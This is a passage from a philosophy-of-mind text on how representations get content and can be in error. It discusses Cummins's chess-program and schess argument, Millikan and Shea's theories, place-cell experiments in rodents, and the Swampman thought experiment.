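LOOK-AHEAD needs a grid of the position in the last column, but it builds a grid of a different position, which is a stalemate. It therefore treats the line as leading to a draw and rejects the move with white's king, although the line's actual final position is not a stalemate.

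### How the program sets a target

The content of the grid is the stalemate, and its target is the position after the three moves. The program makes an error because the target does not fit the content. Cummins calls a mechanism whose function is to represent a certain thing an "intender", and he holds that intenders determine targets. Intenders are easy to find in a program. Suppose the program has a variable named POSITION_AFTER_M, where M is the line of moves. The rest of the program treats any grid stored under that name as the position after those moves, whatever the grid shows. The state of the world often helps determine the target too. A mechanism for representing the current position always has the current position as its target, but the game determines what that position is.

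The same grid would have been correct if the game had reached the stalemate and the mechanism for representing the current position had produced it. Cummins makes the same point about Pavlov's dog, which has learned to expect food when a bell rings. The bell triggers a signal that means *food*. This signal is an error if it comes from a mechanism for representing what the dog is hearing, but not if it comes from a mechanism for representing what will happen next.

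Error in this sense differs from falsehood. Cummins imagines a student who has learned that people recognise letters more easily in words than alone. This is true, but the effect also occurs with made-up words that people can pronounce. An exam asks which statement best describes the effect, and the student chooses the one that mentions only real words. Her answer is true, but it is still an error, because the target was the best answer on the list.

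### The argument in steps

Cummins's argument against use-based theories runs roughly as follows.

1. A representation is in error on a given occasion if its target does not fit its content.
2. Error is therefore possible only if content and target can vary independently.
3. Use-based theories identify a representation's content with its target in cases of correct use.
4. To explain content in this way, a theory has to say which uses are correct without relying on what the representation means.
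5. No theory can do this, because a system could meet any natural condition we choose and still be wrong.
6. Use-based theories therefore cannot distinguish the misuse of a representation from the correct use of a representation with a different content.

Step 3 applies to more theories than this report has so far called "use-based", because for Cummins, using a representation just means applying it to a target. *More about Error* counts causal theories as use theories because they identify a signal's content with whatever a detector applies it to when the detector succeeds. Theories based on selection also count, because they identify the content with the targets the signal had on the occasions that explain why the mechanism was copied.

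Simms (2004), in *Form and Content in Mental Representation*, disputes this classification. He argues that some theories that say the mind works with language-like symbols may tie a symbol's content to its form, and that the line between use theories and others is less clear than Cummins thinks. Cummins's definition also makes it easy to overlook the consumer, and by "use" Millikan and Papineau mainly mean the consumer's response.

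### Conceptual role semantics and schess

Cummins argues mainly against conceptual role semantics, the general view behind Ned Block's account of the concept of a dog. On this view, a representation's content is its role in the system's reasoning, which includes what leads the system to form it and what the system infers from it. The view has some intuitive appeal, since someone who cannot infer that President McKinley is dead from the fact that he was assassinated does not seem to have the concept of assassination.

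Cummins defends the view against the familiar objection that any change in a person's beliefs would change the content of all of them. We can define a representation's role by everything the system could infer from it in any possible state, which depends on how the system is built and not on what it believes. The grids in two copies of the chess program would then have the same content even if the copies were playing different games. Adding a new basic symbol to one copy could still change the content of its other symbols, but Cummins is not sure this is a bad result.

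His own objection is that conceptual role semantics makes explanations trivial. We would like to say that the program conceded a draw because it mistook one position for another. But on this view, the grid gets its content partly from the fact that storing it in this place leads the program to concede a draw. So we have said only that the program conceded a draw because it was in a state that leads it to concede draws.

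Cummins compares this to an imaginary use of valence in chemistry, in which chemists give each element a number only so that any combination adding up to zero would be a compound. The numbers would summarise the fact that two hydrogen atoms combine with one oxygen atom, but they couldn't explain it. Block had replied that a conceptual role is a complex disposition, with many other causes and effects besides the one we want to explain. Cummins answers that we can't explain why opium puts people to sleep by saying that it has the power to do so, and that adding that opium also makes people high doesn't help.

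He then asks how the view could allow for error. He imagines a game called schess, in which what the program did was a winning move. If the content of the grid is its role in this program, that role includes what the program did with it on this occasion. We then have no reason to say that the program played chess badly rather than schess perfectly. Any evidence of a mistake is better evidence that we have misunderstood what the grid means.

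Cummins argues on his opponents' behalf that although anyone who looks at the grid can see a stalemate, this tells us only what the grid represents to us. To find out what it represents in the program, we have to look at what the program does with it.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke had raised a similar problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that someone has never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines a function called quus, which agrees with addition for smaller numbers:

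x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

All her past answers fit both functions. When asked for 68 + 57, she says 125, but if she had meant quus by "plus" all along, she should have said 5. Kripke asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant addition. Her dispositions do not seem to settle this, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. If someone regularly forgets to carry, we want to say he adds badly, but a theory based on his dispositions would imply that he correctly computes some other function.

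That last point is the same as Cummins's point about schess. But Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about which function the person meant, while Cummins thinks there is a fact about what the grid represents and that use-based theories are wrong about what determines it.

Cummins gives his own example of a device that adds 19, 18 and 25. The units come to 22, so it correctly writes a 2 in the units column and should carry 20. Instead, it constructs a representation of 10, writes a 5 in the tens column, and gets 52 when the answer is 62. We can say that the device is an adder that misrepresented a carry, or that it is a "shmadder" and did exactly what shmadders do. Cummins admits that there is little reason to prefer one description to the other.

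He thinks the difference matters more when we want to know whether a system reasoned badly or reasoned well from bad information. Suppose someone has distorted memories of his parents and plans a wedding badly. If we say he is a bad planner, we can't easily explain why his plans work well when his family isn't involved. Similarly, if LOOK-AHEAD draws the right conclusion from every other grid, the fault probably lies in how it built this one. This seems right, but our evidence for it is how the system uses its representations on other occasions. Use-based theorists can appeal to the same evidence, as long as their theory lets them leave out the faulty use.

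### Ways of excluding the bad uses

A defender of conceptual role semantics could say that content depends on how the program would ideally use the grid. But we can't tell what the ideal is, or which of the program's uses are mistakes, until we know which game it is playing, and it may already be an ideal schess player. Appealing to success doesn't help either, because conceding the draw is a failure at chess and a success at schess.

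Davidson, Dennett and the philosopher John Pollock looked to rationality for an independent standard. On their approach, we can credit a system with beliefs and goals only if it is at least fairly rational, so its irrational uses of a representation are a sign of error. Cummins objects that what is rational for a system depends partly on what it can represent, since rationality can't require a belief the system can't form. He also points out that cognitive scientists have been most successful at explaining early vision and language processing, which we don't normally assess as rational or irrational. This second objection is especially strong for simple animals. A toad with a damaged thalamus lunges at a hand because part of its brain is missing, and calling the lunge irrational adds nothing to that explanation. Finally, Cummins says that researchers want to use representation to explain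 how rational thought is possible, which they can't do if rationality explains representation.

Linguists make a similar distinction between competence and performance. A speaker's competence is roughly how she would use her language if she never ran out of memory or made a slip. Similarly, one could say that the correct uses of a representation are those that would remain without breakdowns or limits on memory and time. But most errors have other causes. A person who mistakes blown paper for a cat in bad light may have a healthy visual system and plenty of time, but misleading evidence. The proposal would count this use of the cat representation as correct. It would also count a badly designed chess program as well designed, as long as its hardware worked.

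In *Meaning and Mental Representation* (1989), Cummins himself accepted that content is relative to an interpretation. The program makes an error if we interpret it as playing chess, but not if we interpret it as playing schess. By 1996 he was embarrassed by this answer. It allows for error only after we have chosen what the grid means, so the grid's role in the program no longer determines its content. Some philosophers are willing to accept this. Egan, for instance, already allows scientists' explanatory interests to settle part of what a neural state represents.

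### Does selection explain things in the wrong order?

Selection seems to provide a standard of correct use that doesn't mention content. The original program plays chess because a programmer meant it to, so it raises the same problem as the thermostat. Suppose instead that people had started with thousands of randomly varied programs and repeatedly copied the ones that beat their opponents at chess. Storing a grid for a future position would have helped these programs win when the grid showed where the pieces would be. How well they played schess would not explain why anyone had copied them. So on a selection-based theory, a grid that shows a stalemate is an error if no stalemate will occur.

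Cummins objects that theories of this kind get the order of explanation wrong. An animal's internal map helps it because the map matches its surroundings, not the other way round. Researchers want to explain an animal's success by the correctness of its representations, and they can't do this if correctness is defined by success.

A selection theorist can answer that two different sets of successes are involved. A bee that follows a dance today finds food because there is food at the location the dance represents. The dance has that content because earlier bees found food by following dances. Their success depended on how dances corresponded to the location of food, and we can describe this correspondence without mentioning content. The correctness of today's dance can then explain the bee's success without circularity.

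Cummins anticipates this kind of reply. He answers that if the match between a map and the world is the whole explanation, it makes no difference whether the map also has the history that would make it a representation. This objection is stronger, and it resembles Ludwig's complaint that Dretske's content arrives too late to explain behaviour. But it is an awkward objection for Cummins, because on his own theory a map is correct only relative to a target, and the function of some mechanism determines the target. If that function comes from selection, correctness depends on history in his theory too.

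### Forced errors

Sometimes a system makes an error because it has no correct representation to use. Cummins calls this a forced error, and defines it by three conditions:

1. The system uses a certain scheme of representations for a certain range of targets.
2. It applies a representation from the scheme to one of these targets.
3. Nothing in the scheme represents that target.

Suppose a mapmaker has only three colours and shows borders by giving neighbouring countries different colours. If four countries all touch one another, two of them must share a colour, and the map will leave out the border between them. Similarly, someone who has no concept of a vole may have to think of one as a mouse. A zoologist who mistakes a vole for a mouse is making an unforced error, because she has the right concept but doesn't use it.

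Psychologists disagree about what causes errors of this kind. Followers of Jean Piaget hold that first-graders get certain arithmetic problems wrong because they lack the representations they need, while their opponents say the children have the representations but process them badly. Cummins argues that a use theory leaves no real difference between these explanations. If content depends on how the children use their representations, a systematic mistake gives the representations a different content.

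His other example comes from Immanuel Kant. Suppose the human visual system can represent space only as Euclidean, the flat geometry taught at school. Space is not exactly Euclidean, so every visual representation of it would be slightly wrong. A use-based theory cannot take the content of these representations from the cases in which they are correct, because there are none. If it instead takes their content from what we apply them to, they represent non-Euclidean space and are correct after all.

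However, most forced errors do not fit this pattern. Cummins's definition requires only that nothing in the scheme fits the present target. A person who has no concept of a vole has often applied MOUSE to mice, so a use-based theory can take the content of MOUSE from those occasions and count its application to a vole as an error. Similarly, a three-colour map can be correct about other groups of countries. Forced error is a problem for use-based theories only if a representation never fits any of its targets, as in the Kantian example or Mendelovici's example of colour.

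A use-based theorist could say that vision represents the layout of space only approximately. The space around us differs far too little from Euclidean space to affect whether someone reaches a cup, so our visual representations may be close enough to count as true. This is plausible, but it implies that Kant's view of vision could not turn out to involve any error. Cummins would reasonably object that a theory of content should not settle that in advance.

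### Content as structural match

Cummins wants a theory that keeps content and use apart. In *Conceptual role semantics and the explanatory role of content* (1992), he suggested that conceptual role semantics is plausible as a theory of targets but not of representational content. In the 1996 book, he argues that a representation represents whatever has the same structure as it does, and that its function determines only what it should match on a given occasion.

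The relevant relation is isomorphism, which also came up in the case of the bee dance. Shea gives a precise account of it. Suppose a pairing I links each part of the representation to exactly one part of the thing represented, and each part of that thing to exactly one part of the representation. Let f be a function that takes us from one part of the representation to another, and let g do the same for the thing represented. The pairing preserves this structure if, for every part x:

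I(f(x)) = g(I(x))

In the chess program, we can pair each entry in the grid with the square in the same row and column of the board. Let f map each entry to the next one on its right, and let g map each square to the next one on its right. Applying f and then crossing to the board leads to the same square as crossing first and then applying g. Cummins can say that the faulty grid represents the stalemate because the pieces are arranged the same way in both, however the program uses the grid.

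This theory can account for forced errors, because a grid or a visual image can have a structure that none of its targets has. A map can also match parts of a city that its owner has never used it to reach, which matters for the rat's map.

### Millikan's reply

Millikan, in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes* (2000), objects that a structure matches indefinitely many things until something determines how to read it. We have to choose which of its parts to consider, which relations between them matter, and what each part corresponds to. She asks what makes the program's grid a correct or incorrect representation of a position when, on some reading, it could represent any position.

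The problem arises even if we consider only natural relations, such as being next to something. We could pair each entry in the grid with the square in the same row but count the columns from the other side. The grid would then match the mirror image of the stalemate, and neighbouring entries would still correspond to neighbouring squares. There are eight such readings, because we can turn the board four ways, with or without reflecting it. Kings, bishops and knights move by the same rules in all these directions, so a stalemate on one reading is a stalemate on all eight. All of LOOK-AHEAD's calculations would fit any of them. We can choose between the readings only by how the program takes in its opponent's moves and makes its own on the real board.

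If we don't restrict the relations, the choice is much wider. As Shea explains, whatever pairing I we choose, and whatever function f we start with in the representation, we can define a corresponding function in the thing represented:

g(y) = I(f(I⁻¹(y)))

Here I⁻¹ maps the board back to the grid. We could therefore pair the entry containing black's king with the square at row 2, column 8, where black's king will actually be after the three moves, and do the same for the other pieces. The remaining entries can be paired with the remaining squares in any order. On this reading, the faulty grid perfectly matches its target, so structural match again yields schess.

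Millikan's solution is to look at the consumer, which here is the rest of the program. It reads grids according to a rule, and the producer's function is to make grids that match the world under that rule. The faulty grid shows a stalemate because the program is designed to read such a grid as a stalemate. The target is still the position after the three moves, so there is still an error.

Cummins denies that the consumer of a representation helps determine its content. As Millikan reports his view, a map can correctly represent a place even if it is upside down for the system that uses it and the system breaks down as a result. She finds it odd that content would depend on what the map is for but not on how the system is supposed to use it. Cummins could appeal to his distinction between accuracy and usefulness, but a map can be accurate only under some way of reading it, and if the user's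 way does not count, it is unclear what would make another way the right one.

His theory also explains little about signals with no relevant internal structure. Millikan quotes his remark that detectors for quite different things might all simply "light up" when their targets are present. The detectors' signals then have almost no content of their own, and nearly all the information they give the system comes from their targets. Most of the explanation of the mouse's alarm or the rat's response to a light must therefore come from function. Millikan avoids the problem by looking for structure in the whole system of signals, so a single bee dance need not have parts that stand for the hive and the sun.

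Millikan also denies that her theory identifies content with actual use. A representation's proper use determines what it should match, and the representation a system actually produces may fail to match that. She suspects that much of her disagreement with Cummins is about words. Cummins uses "representation" for a structure considered apart from its target, while she uses it for a structure that already has the job of matching something in particular. In her view, both explain error by appealing to what a mechanism is supposed to do.

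Millikan does not answer Cummins's criticisms of her theory one by one because, she says, the philosopher Graham Macdonald had already explained in a review of Cummins's book that they rest on misstatements of her position. She doesn't repeat his explanation, but one likely misstatement is Cummins's claim that her theory equates correct use with adaptive use. He then describes useful representations that are not correct. But Millikan's theory allows a use to be helpful on a particular occasion without being correct, as when a false dance leads a bee to food by accident.

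Press (2008), in *The scientific use of "representation" and "function"*, agrees with Cummins that use theories make scientific explanations empty, but thinks Cummins's own theory faces a fatal objection. He therefore proposes a different theory that also keeps content independent of use.

### Which theories the argument defeats

Cummins's argument works against theories on which every use of a representation, or every disposition to use it, helps determine its content. These include the crude causal theory and conceptual role semantics with no restriction on which inferences matter. If every use helps determine the content, no use can be a misuse. Restricting the inferences to a privileged set would avoid this problem, but only if the theorist can identify the set without first assuming what the representation means.

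Success semantics is vulnerable to this argument if it has no separate account of desires. Whether conceding a draw counts as success depends on whether the program's goal is to win at chess or at schess, just as the cookie-lover's walk to the cupboard could have satisfied a desire for crackers. Papineau's appeal to selection therefore both fills a gap in the account of desires and prevents us from reinterpreting a failure as a success.

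The argument does not defeat Millikan's or Papineau's theories, because step 5 is too strong. Cummins supports that step by saying that "nature never guarantees accurate representation" and that the history of epistemology should have taught us that nothing else does either. It is plausible that no evidence guarantees in advance that a use is correct, but a theory of content can use facts about what happened afterwards. A frog can't be certain that a dark speck is food before it snaps, but whether the snap feeds it depends on whether food was there. The theorist also has to exclude lucky successes, which Millikan does by appealing to Normal conditions.

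These theories also satisfy step 2. The history of a whole population determines what a dance at 40 degrees means, while a particular scout's dance is about food near her own hive today. The meaning can stay the same while what the dance is about changes, so the two can fail to match. Cummins's argument does require Millikan and Papineau to say which past effects count without relying on the signal's content. In the frog's case, it was unclear whether they could do this precisely enough to choose between *food* and *small, dark, moving thing*.

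## The rat's map: stored information, later use and learning history

Many neuroscientists think that a rat has something like a map in its hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation. In the 1970s John O'Keefe and his colleagues found that some neurons there fire when the rat is in a particular location, and called them place cells. In a square box, one place cell might fire only in the top right corner and another only halfway down the left side. From the activity of enough of these cells, an observer can tell very accurately where the rat is.

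Place cells also fire when the rat is somewhere else. While it rests or sleeps, they fire in sequences that correspond to routes. Neuroscientists call this replay when the rat has taken the route before, and preplay when it is about to take it. According to Shea, preplayed routes lead to places where the rat has found or seen food.

### Firing with no present cause

Suppose a place cell for the corner of a box fires 100 bursts, 70 while the rat is in the corner and 30 during replay or preplay elsewhere. The probability that the rat is in the corner, given a burst, is 0.7. The cell does not indicate the corner on Dretske's strict definition, but it does on the looser, probabilistic one. If every burst means *the rat is in the corner*, however, the 30 bursts elsewhere are errors. This seems wrong, because a rat planning a trip to the corner is not mistaken about where it is.

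An informational theorist could say that only the bursts that occur while the rat is moving determine what the cell is about, and that the cell is still about the same place when it fires during rest. This is sensible, but we need a reason to treat the two kinds of burst differently. The obvious reason is that the rest of the brain uses one kind to keep track of where the rat is and the other to work out where the rat could go.

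The order of the bursts is harder to explain by their causes. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) mentions place-cell sequences that researchers interpret as imagined maze routes that the mouse has not experienced. The mouse's past contact with a place might explain what a single cell is about. But a journey that never happened cannot have caused the sequence, so something else must determine whether its order is right or wrong.

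### Shea's theory

In his 2018 book, Shea starts from the rat's success in getting to food and asks what explains it. His theory applies to a system that meets three conditions:

1. The system produces some outcome robustly, which means that it reaches the same result from various starting points and in spite of disturbances.
2. Past outcomes of this kind help to explain why the system still produces them. Natural selection may have favoured them, the system may have learned from feedback, or they may have kept the organism alive.
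3. The system produces the outcome by means of internal states that correlate with conditions in the world or share a structure with them.

Shea calls an outcome that meets the first two conditions a task function. On his account, an internal state represents a condition when its correlation or structural correspondence with that condition directly explains how the system performs its task functions. This is stricter than his 2007 requirement that a signal carry information about its content, because the information must now explain the system's success. Unlike Millikan, he does not need to find a consumer for each signal. A single place cell has no obvious consumer during preplay, since its firing matters only together with that of many others.

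The theory is easiest to follow with a simple machine, adapted here from one of Shea's examples. The machine moves along a line and recharges at a power source at position 10. One register, r, normally equals the machine's position, x. Another, t, is fixed at 10. The machine calculates the difference

d = t − r

and drives its wheels until d is 0. If it starts at position 3, d is 7, and it moves 7 units to the power source. Now suppose that a fault makes r read 2 units too high. Then d = 10 − (x + 2) = 8 − x, so the machine stops at position 8 and does not recharge. Reaching position 10 is its task function, because doing so in the past has kept it running. It reached position 10 because r matched its position, so r represents its position. At position 8, r represents the machine as being at 10, which is false, and this explains why it stopped too soon.

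In the rat, the important relation is that place cells for nearby places tend to activate one another, whether or not the cells are neighbours in the hippocampus. Shea supposes, as a simplification, that the rat's brain runs through several sequences that lead to food and picks the quickest. This works because two cells activate one another if and only if the places they are paired with are close together. This is a structural correspondence, like the one between the chess program's grid and the board.

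As Millikan pointed out in reply to Cummins, it is easy to find some correspondence between any two things. Shea therefore counts only correspondences that the system actually exploits in performing its task functions. A correspondence is exploitable only if the system's processing is sensitive to the relation between the internal states (here, activating one another) and the matching relation in the world (being close together) matters to those functions. When the system exploits such a correspondence, the joint activation of two place cells represents that the places are close together. Bee dances correspond to directions just as systematically, but followers don't compare one dance with another, so Shea does not think they exploit a correspondence of this kind.

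Suppose a rat can reach food by a left-hand route of 80 cm or a right-hand route of 120 cm, and that its place cells run through a route at 2 cm per millisecond (an invented figure). The sequences take 40 and 60 milliseconds, so the rat goes left. If learning has made some links on the right too strong, and the right-hand sequence takes only 30 milliseconds, the map represents that route as 60 cm long. The rat goes right and walks 40 cm further than it needed to. It still gets the food, so a wrong map can explain an inefficient success as well as a failure.

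A single sequence can also be wrong when the map is right. If noise makes the cell for the food's location fire straight after the cell for the rat's current location, the sequence wrongly represents the two places as adjacent, even though the lasting links between the cells are correct. If someone has taken the food away, the sequence may still represent the route correctly, while another signal misrepresents what is at the end of it.

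Real maps are never exact, so Shea allows an approximate correspondence to determine content. When there are several candidates, he suggests choosing the correspondence that would most improve the system's chances of success if it became more accurate. A closer match between the sequences and distances would help the rat find short routes, while a closer match with differences in brightness would help only if brightness happened to correlate with distance.

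### Switching on the wrong place cells

Recordings show that the firing of place cells correlates with an animal's location, but not that the animal uses these cells. Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, tested whether it does by making place cells fire in the wrong place. Mice with their heads held still ran along a two-metre corridor in virtual reality. To get sugar water, they had to wait for three seconds in a certain zone and lick at least three times. The trial ended if a mouse licked more than ten times outside the zone or ran into the back wall. Before any stimulation, the mice succeeded on 61 per cent of trials.

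The team had altered neurons in the hippocampus so that they glowed when active and could be switched on with light. They recorded about 605 neurons per session, including about 141 place cells. Then, for ten minutes, they used a laser to activate a chosen group of neurons for one second whenever the mouse crossed the middle of the corridor.

| Neurons activated mid-corridor | Sessions | Licking mid-corridor | Time spent beyond the reward zone |
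|---|---|---|---|
| Place cells for the reward zone | 12 | Increased | Decreased |
| Place cells for the start of the corridor | 9 | No increase | Increased |
| Neurons that were not place cells | 10 | No increase | No significant change |
| None | 12 | No increase | No significant change |

On average, only about 15 reward-zone cells responded to the laser. More neurons responded in sessions that targeted other kinds of neuron, so a general increase in activity does not explain the licking.

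During these ten minutes, the reward-zone cells fired both in the middle of the corridor and in the reward zone. On the crude causal theory, they came to mean *middle or reward zone*, so the mice made no mistake. On Shea's theory, their meaning depends on which correlation explains how the mice had been getting sugar water. The mice had got it by licking in the reward zone, never in the middle. The firing in the middle therefore misrepresented where the mouse was, which explains the wasted licks.

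The cells might instead have triggered licking directly, without representing a location, but the results from the start-zone cells make this less likely. When Robinson and colleagues activated those cells mid-corridor, the mice ran past the reward zone more often than in the reward-zone sessions, as if they thought they had further to go.

Reward-zone cells may represent the nearness of a reward rather than a particular place. *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward* describes an experiment designed to separate these possibilities, in which researchers moved a hidden 50 cm reward zone to different parts of a 450 cm virtual track. Either content would have been false in the middle of the two-metre corridor, where the mice were neither in the reward zone nor about to get a reward.

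The stimulation also led the mice to slow down earlier and earlier during the reward-zone sessions, until they were slowing before the laser came on. Afterwards, many place cells fired nearer to the middle of the corridor than before, and the mice licked less in the real reward zone. The cells' correlations with location had therefore changed, but on Shea's theory a new correlation does not give the cells new content until it helps to explain some success. If the experimenters had started giving sugar water in the middle, the same firing might in time have come to represent the middle correctly.

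Other experiments suggest that animals don't always use the information in their place cells. *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task* reports that animals needed hippocampal activity during decisions when they navigated by the layout of an arena, but not when they navigated by directions relative to their own bodies. In *Optogenetic frequency scrambling of hippocampal theta oscillations dissociates working memory retrieval*, researchers disrupted a rhythm that helps to coordinate the hippocampus, which significantly changed the activity of only about 6 per cent of the 1,849 cells they recorded. The paper's main claim is that memory retrieval can be dissociated from the hippocampal code for place and time.

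### A map before it has a use

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with 14 choice points. Rats that found food at the end every day made fewer and fewer errors, while rats that never found food improved only a little. A third group found no food until the eleventh day, and on the twelfth they made about as few errors as the rats that had found it all along. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the rats seem to have learned the layout of the maze before they had a reason to show it.

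Suppose these rats had a map of the maze, made of links between place cells. If a map has content only once it has helped the rat to succeed, this map represented nothing on the tenth day. But we want to explain the rats' success on the twelfth day by saying that they already had a correct map. This difficulty resembles Ludwig's objection that, on Dretske's account, a state acquires its content too late to explain the behaviour.

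The general problem remains even if the rats had been using their maps all along, perhaps to get to the end and out of the maze. Cummins and four colleagues set out this problem in "Representation and Unexploited Content" (2006), arguing that a system can have a representation with content it cannot yet exploit. When the system learns to exploit this content, we explain what it has learned by saying that the content was already there. Use-based theories rule out this explanation because, on these theories, the content comes from being exploited.

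Shea describes a driverless car that Cummins had invented ten years earlier. A pin runs along a winding slit in a card and steers the front wheels. As the car moves forward, its back wheels pull the card through, so the car turns wherever the slit bends. If the slit has the same shape as the track, the car reaches the end without hitting the sides. Suppose an engineer then adds a device that measures the card's length to work out how much fuel the car will need. The card's length corresponded to the track's length before anyone added the device, so for Cummins, who takes structural match to be the whole of content, the card already represented the track's length.

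One reply appeals to the function of the mechanism that makes the map. Rats' ancestors presumably benefited from maps in which the links between cells matched the distances between places. On Millikan's theory, the mechanism therefore has the function of producing such maps, and each new map gets a derived function from it, like the chameleon's new shade of brown. The unrewarded rat's map thus had content on the tenth day, and would have been false if it had linked the wrong places. Shea can say something similar, since he thinks a rat's return to food probably gets a function from the evolution of its whole navigation system.

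But the mechanism's function may not be specific enough. Shea notes that infants seem to have an evolved mechanism for learning to recognise people by their faces, so when an infant learns a new face, the resulting state has the function of tracking that person, even before it has brought any reward. He contrasts this with classical conditioning, which is much more general. Its function is only to track something useful that goes with a sensory pattern, so a new association has a very indeterminate function until the animal uses it. The rat's map looks more like the infant's case. However, Robinson and colleagues note that hippocampal neurons also fire in sequences during experiences that have nothing to do with space, so the mechanism's function may be broader than mapping places.

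The reply works well for the distances in the rat's map, but it does not cover everything the map matches. A map that gets the distances right will also get the relative sizes of different areas right, even if no rat has ever used a map to compare areas. If a rat then learned to compare them, a use-based theorist would have to say that its map had not represented areas before. I think she can accept this, because the fact that the map already matched the areas is enough to explain how the rat could learn.

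Cummins could then ask why we need more than a correspondence to explain the rat's success in reaching food. Shea answers that a correspondence explains how the rat reaches the food, but only the rat's history explains why reaching it counts as a success.

Researchers can now create a test case artificially. *All-optical physiology resolves a synaptic basis for behavioral timescale plasticity* describes an experiment that used light to activate single hippocampal cells whenever a mouse reached the 90 cm point of a virtual track. After 20 trials, the researchers looked for changes in where the cells fired, and they report that the stimulation engaged the process by which place cells form. Suppose a cell comes to fire at 90 cm in this way and nothing in the brain has yet used its firing. The cell represents nothing if content requires past use of that very cell, but it probably already represents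 the 90 cm point if content comes from the function of the map-making mechanism, because that mechanism has responded to the light as it would to a natural burst of activity.

Another reply is that a state can represent something if the system could use it, whether or not it does. Baker and colleagues distinguish whether a state carries information, whether that information is useful, whether its format is usable, and whether anything uses it. The retina's output, for example, carries information about which object the animal is looking at, but the brain needs to process that information further before it can easily use it. They report that some researchers count useful or usable information as a representation even if nothing uses it. The unrewarded rat's map would then count as a representation. Learning to solve a maze is a different task from solving it, and the maze's layout is useful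 for learning even when there is no food.

The difficulty with this reply is that what is useful depends on the task. The texture of the walls doesn't matter to a rat running through the maze, but Baker and colleagues point out that it might matter to one looking for a place to climb out. If every possible task counts, a rat's brain represents almost everything it has usable information about. Otherwise, something has to determine which tasks count, and Baker and colleagues say that a comprehensive theory of collections of tasks remains an open challenge. They think different definitions of representation suit different research, and they don't offer usability as the only correct one. That may be enough for a neuroscientist, but it leaves a theory of error with the same problem as the chess program, which made a mistake only if we had already decided that it was playing chess.

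### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson described an accidental double like Millikan's. He imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and turning it, by coincidence, into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, now known as Swampman, goes to Davidson's house and seems to recognise his friends. Davidson denied that it has any thoughts, because it has never encountered the things its thoughts would be about.

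Swampman also lacks thoughts under theories that base content on natural selection. If learning can create functions only because the learning mechanism evolved, he will never have any, however long he lives. Under Dretske's theory, he should be able to acquire some, because learning within one lifetime turns a detector into a representation.

To explain why history matters, Shea imagines an earthquake in a workshop throwing together a machine like the one that recharges at position 10. It has never recharged, but it reliably moves to 10 and stops. Then an aftershock changes t from 10 to 8, and the machine reliably stops at 8 instead. We could say that the aftershock broke the machine or that it gave the machine a new goal, and nothing about the machine makes one description more correct than the other. If success is whatever a system is now disposed to achieve, then any lasting fault changes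 what counts as success, and the system can never be reliably wrong. But a guided missile can reliably land a kilometre north of its target because it misrepresents its own location.

If the machine has recharged at 10 before the aftershock, stopping at 8 is a failure, since the machine is still running partly because it went to 10. Similarly, the states of a newly formed swamp monkey that reaches for grapes would start to acquire content once its reaching had fed it or it had learned from the results. Shea applies even this short delay only to simple, unconscious states, and allows that a human double might have conscious thoughts with content from the beginning. This makes his view much easier to accept than Millikan's, although it doesn't settle the human case, which people find most troubling.

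A second swamp monkey might always reach 15 degrees to the right of any grape. Shea says that at first neither monkey is getting it right or wrong in any substantial sense. This is hard to believe, since the second monkey will go hungry if it carries on. We could try to define success by what will benefit the creature in the future, without mentioning its past. Shea objects that almost anything a creature does would benefit it in some circumstances, and that a future benefit cannot explain why it behaves as it does now. One could answer his first point by considering only the creature's actual surroundings. But even if we agreed that the second monkey is failing, we still would not know whether it misrepresents where the grape is or sees the grape correctly and reaches badly.

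Millikan and Papineau defend the stricter view in other ways. Millikan argues that humans form a kind because of their shared ancestry, so we can't assume that generalisations about humans apply to Swampman. Shea replies that Swampman would fall off a cliff just as a human would, and that Millikan does not explain why content should depend on ancestry when falling does not. Papineau argues that his theory describes what content has turned out to be in the actual world, where there are no swamp creatures. If there were many of them, we might explain behaviour differently. Shea is sympathetic, but adds that generalisations covering both ordinary animals and swamp creatures would explain less, because they would leave out the link between how a system works and why it works that way.

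### Where does organised use come from?

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that existing theories cannot explain how a physical system first came to represent anything. She applies this to Millikan, Papineau, Neander and Shea, and to several theories that do not appeal to selection. She accepts that natural selection can operate without representations, but argues that it gives a state content only if the rest of the system already uses that state to guide what it does. In her view, a system organised this way is already representational, so the change we wanted to explain has already happened. If we explain the organisation by an earlier one, the same question arises again. She compares this to using genetic replication to explain the first thing that could copy itself.

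The earlier use does not seem to have to involve content, so this does not seem to be a serious problem. In the first of the mutant rabbits that freeze near dogs, we can describe what the neurons responsible did entirely in terms of cells and muscles. On Millikan's theory, those neurons did not yet represent anything. Such neurons came to represent dogs because freezing near dogs helped the rabbits survive and the mutation spread. The earthquake machine makes a similar transition within its own lifetime, when it first recharges.

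Wu anticipates the reply that the states can be described physically, and answers that a physical description does not explain why they count as representations. But a theory of content is meant to explain that. Millikan's answer appeals to the neurons' past effects. One may reject it, but it does not assume that the first rabbit represented anything.

Wu's argument is stronger if we accept her full definition of representation, which requires that an error count as a failure within the system's own organisation and not just for an observer. This is close to Bickhard's demand that an animal be able to detect its own mistakes. The rabbits' neurons do not meet that demand, because a rabbit that freezes near a dog-shaped bush may never find out that there was no dog. Selection for freezing does not explain how animals came to detect such errors, so a theorist who accepts the demand would need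 a separate explanation.

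## Face-selective brain areas and trained neural networks: how use and error are tested

Robinson and colleagues tested whether mice use their place cells by switching the cells on and watching what the mice did. Most brain research only records activity and looks for information in it. For example, a researcher might scan people's brains while they look at pictures, then train a computer program, called a decoder, to tell from the scans which kind of picture each person saw. If the decoder also works on scans it wasn't trained on, the activity carries information about the pictures, but the rest of the brain may not use that information.

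*Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* argues that what an experimenter can decode from a brain area may differ from what the rest of the cortex receives from it. One way to test for a difference is to check whether the information in an area rises and falls with people's performance. Mark Williams, Sabin Dang and Nancy Kanwisher did this in 2007 while people sorted objects into categories. Patterns of activity carried information about the category in both the early visual areas and the lateral occipital complex, a later area that helps people recognise objects. The pattern was stronger for correct answers than for wrong ones only in the later area.

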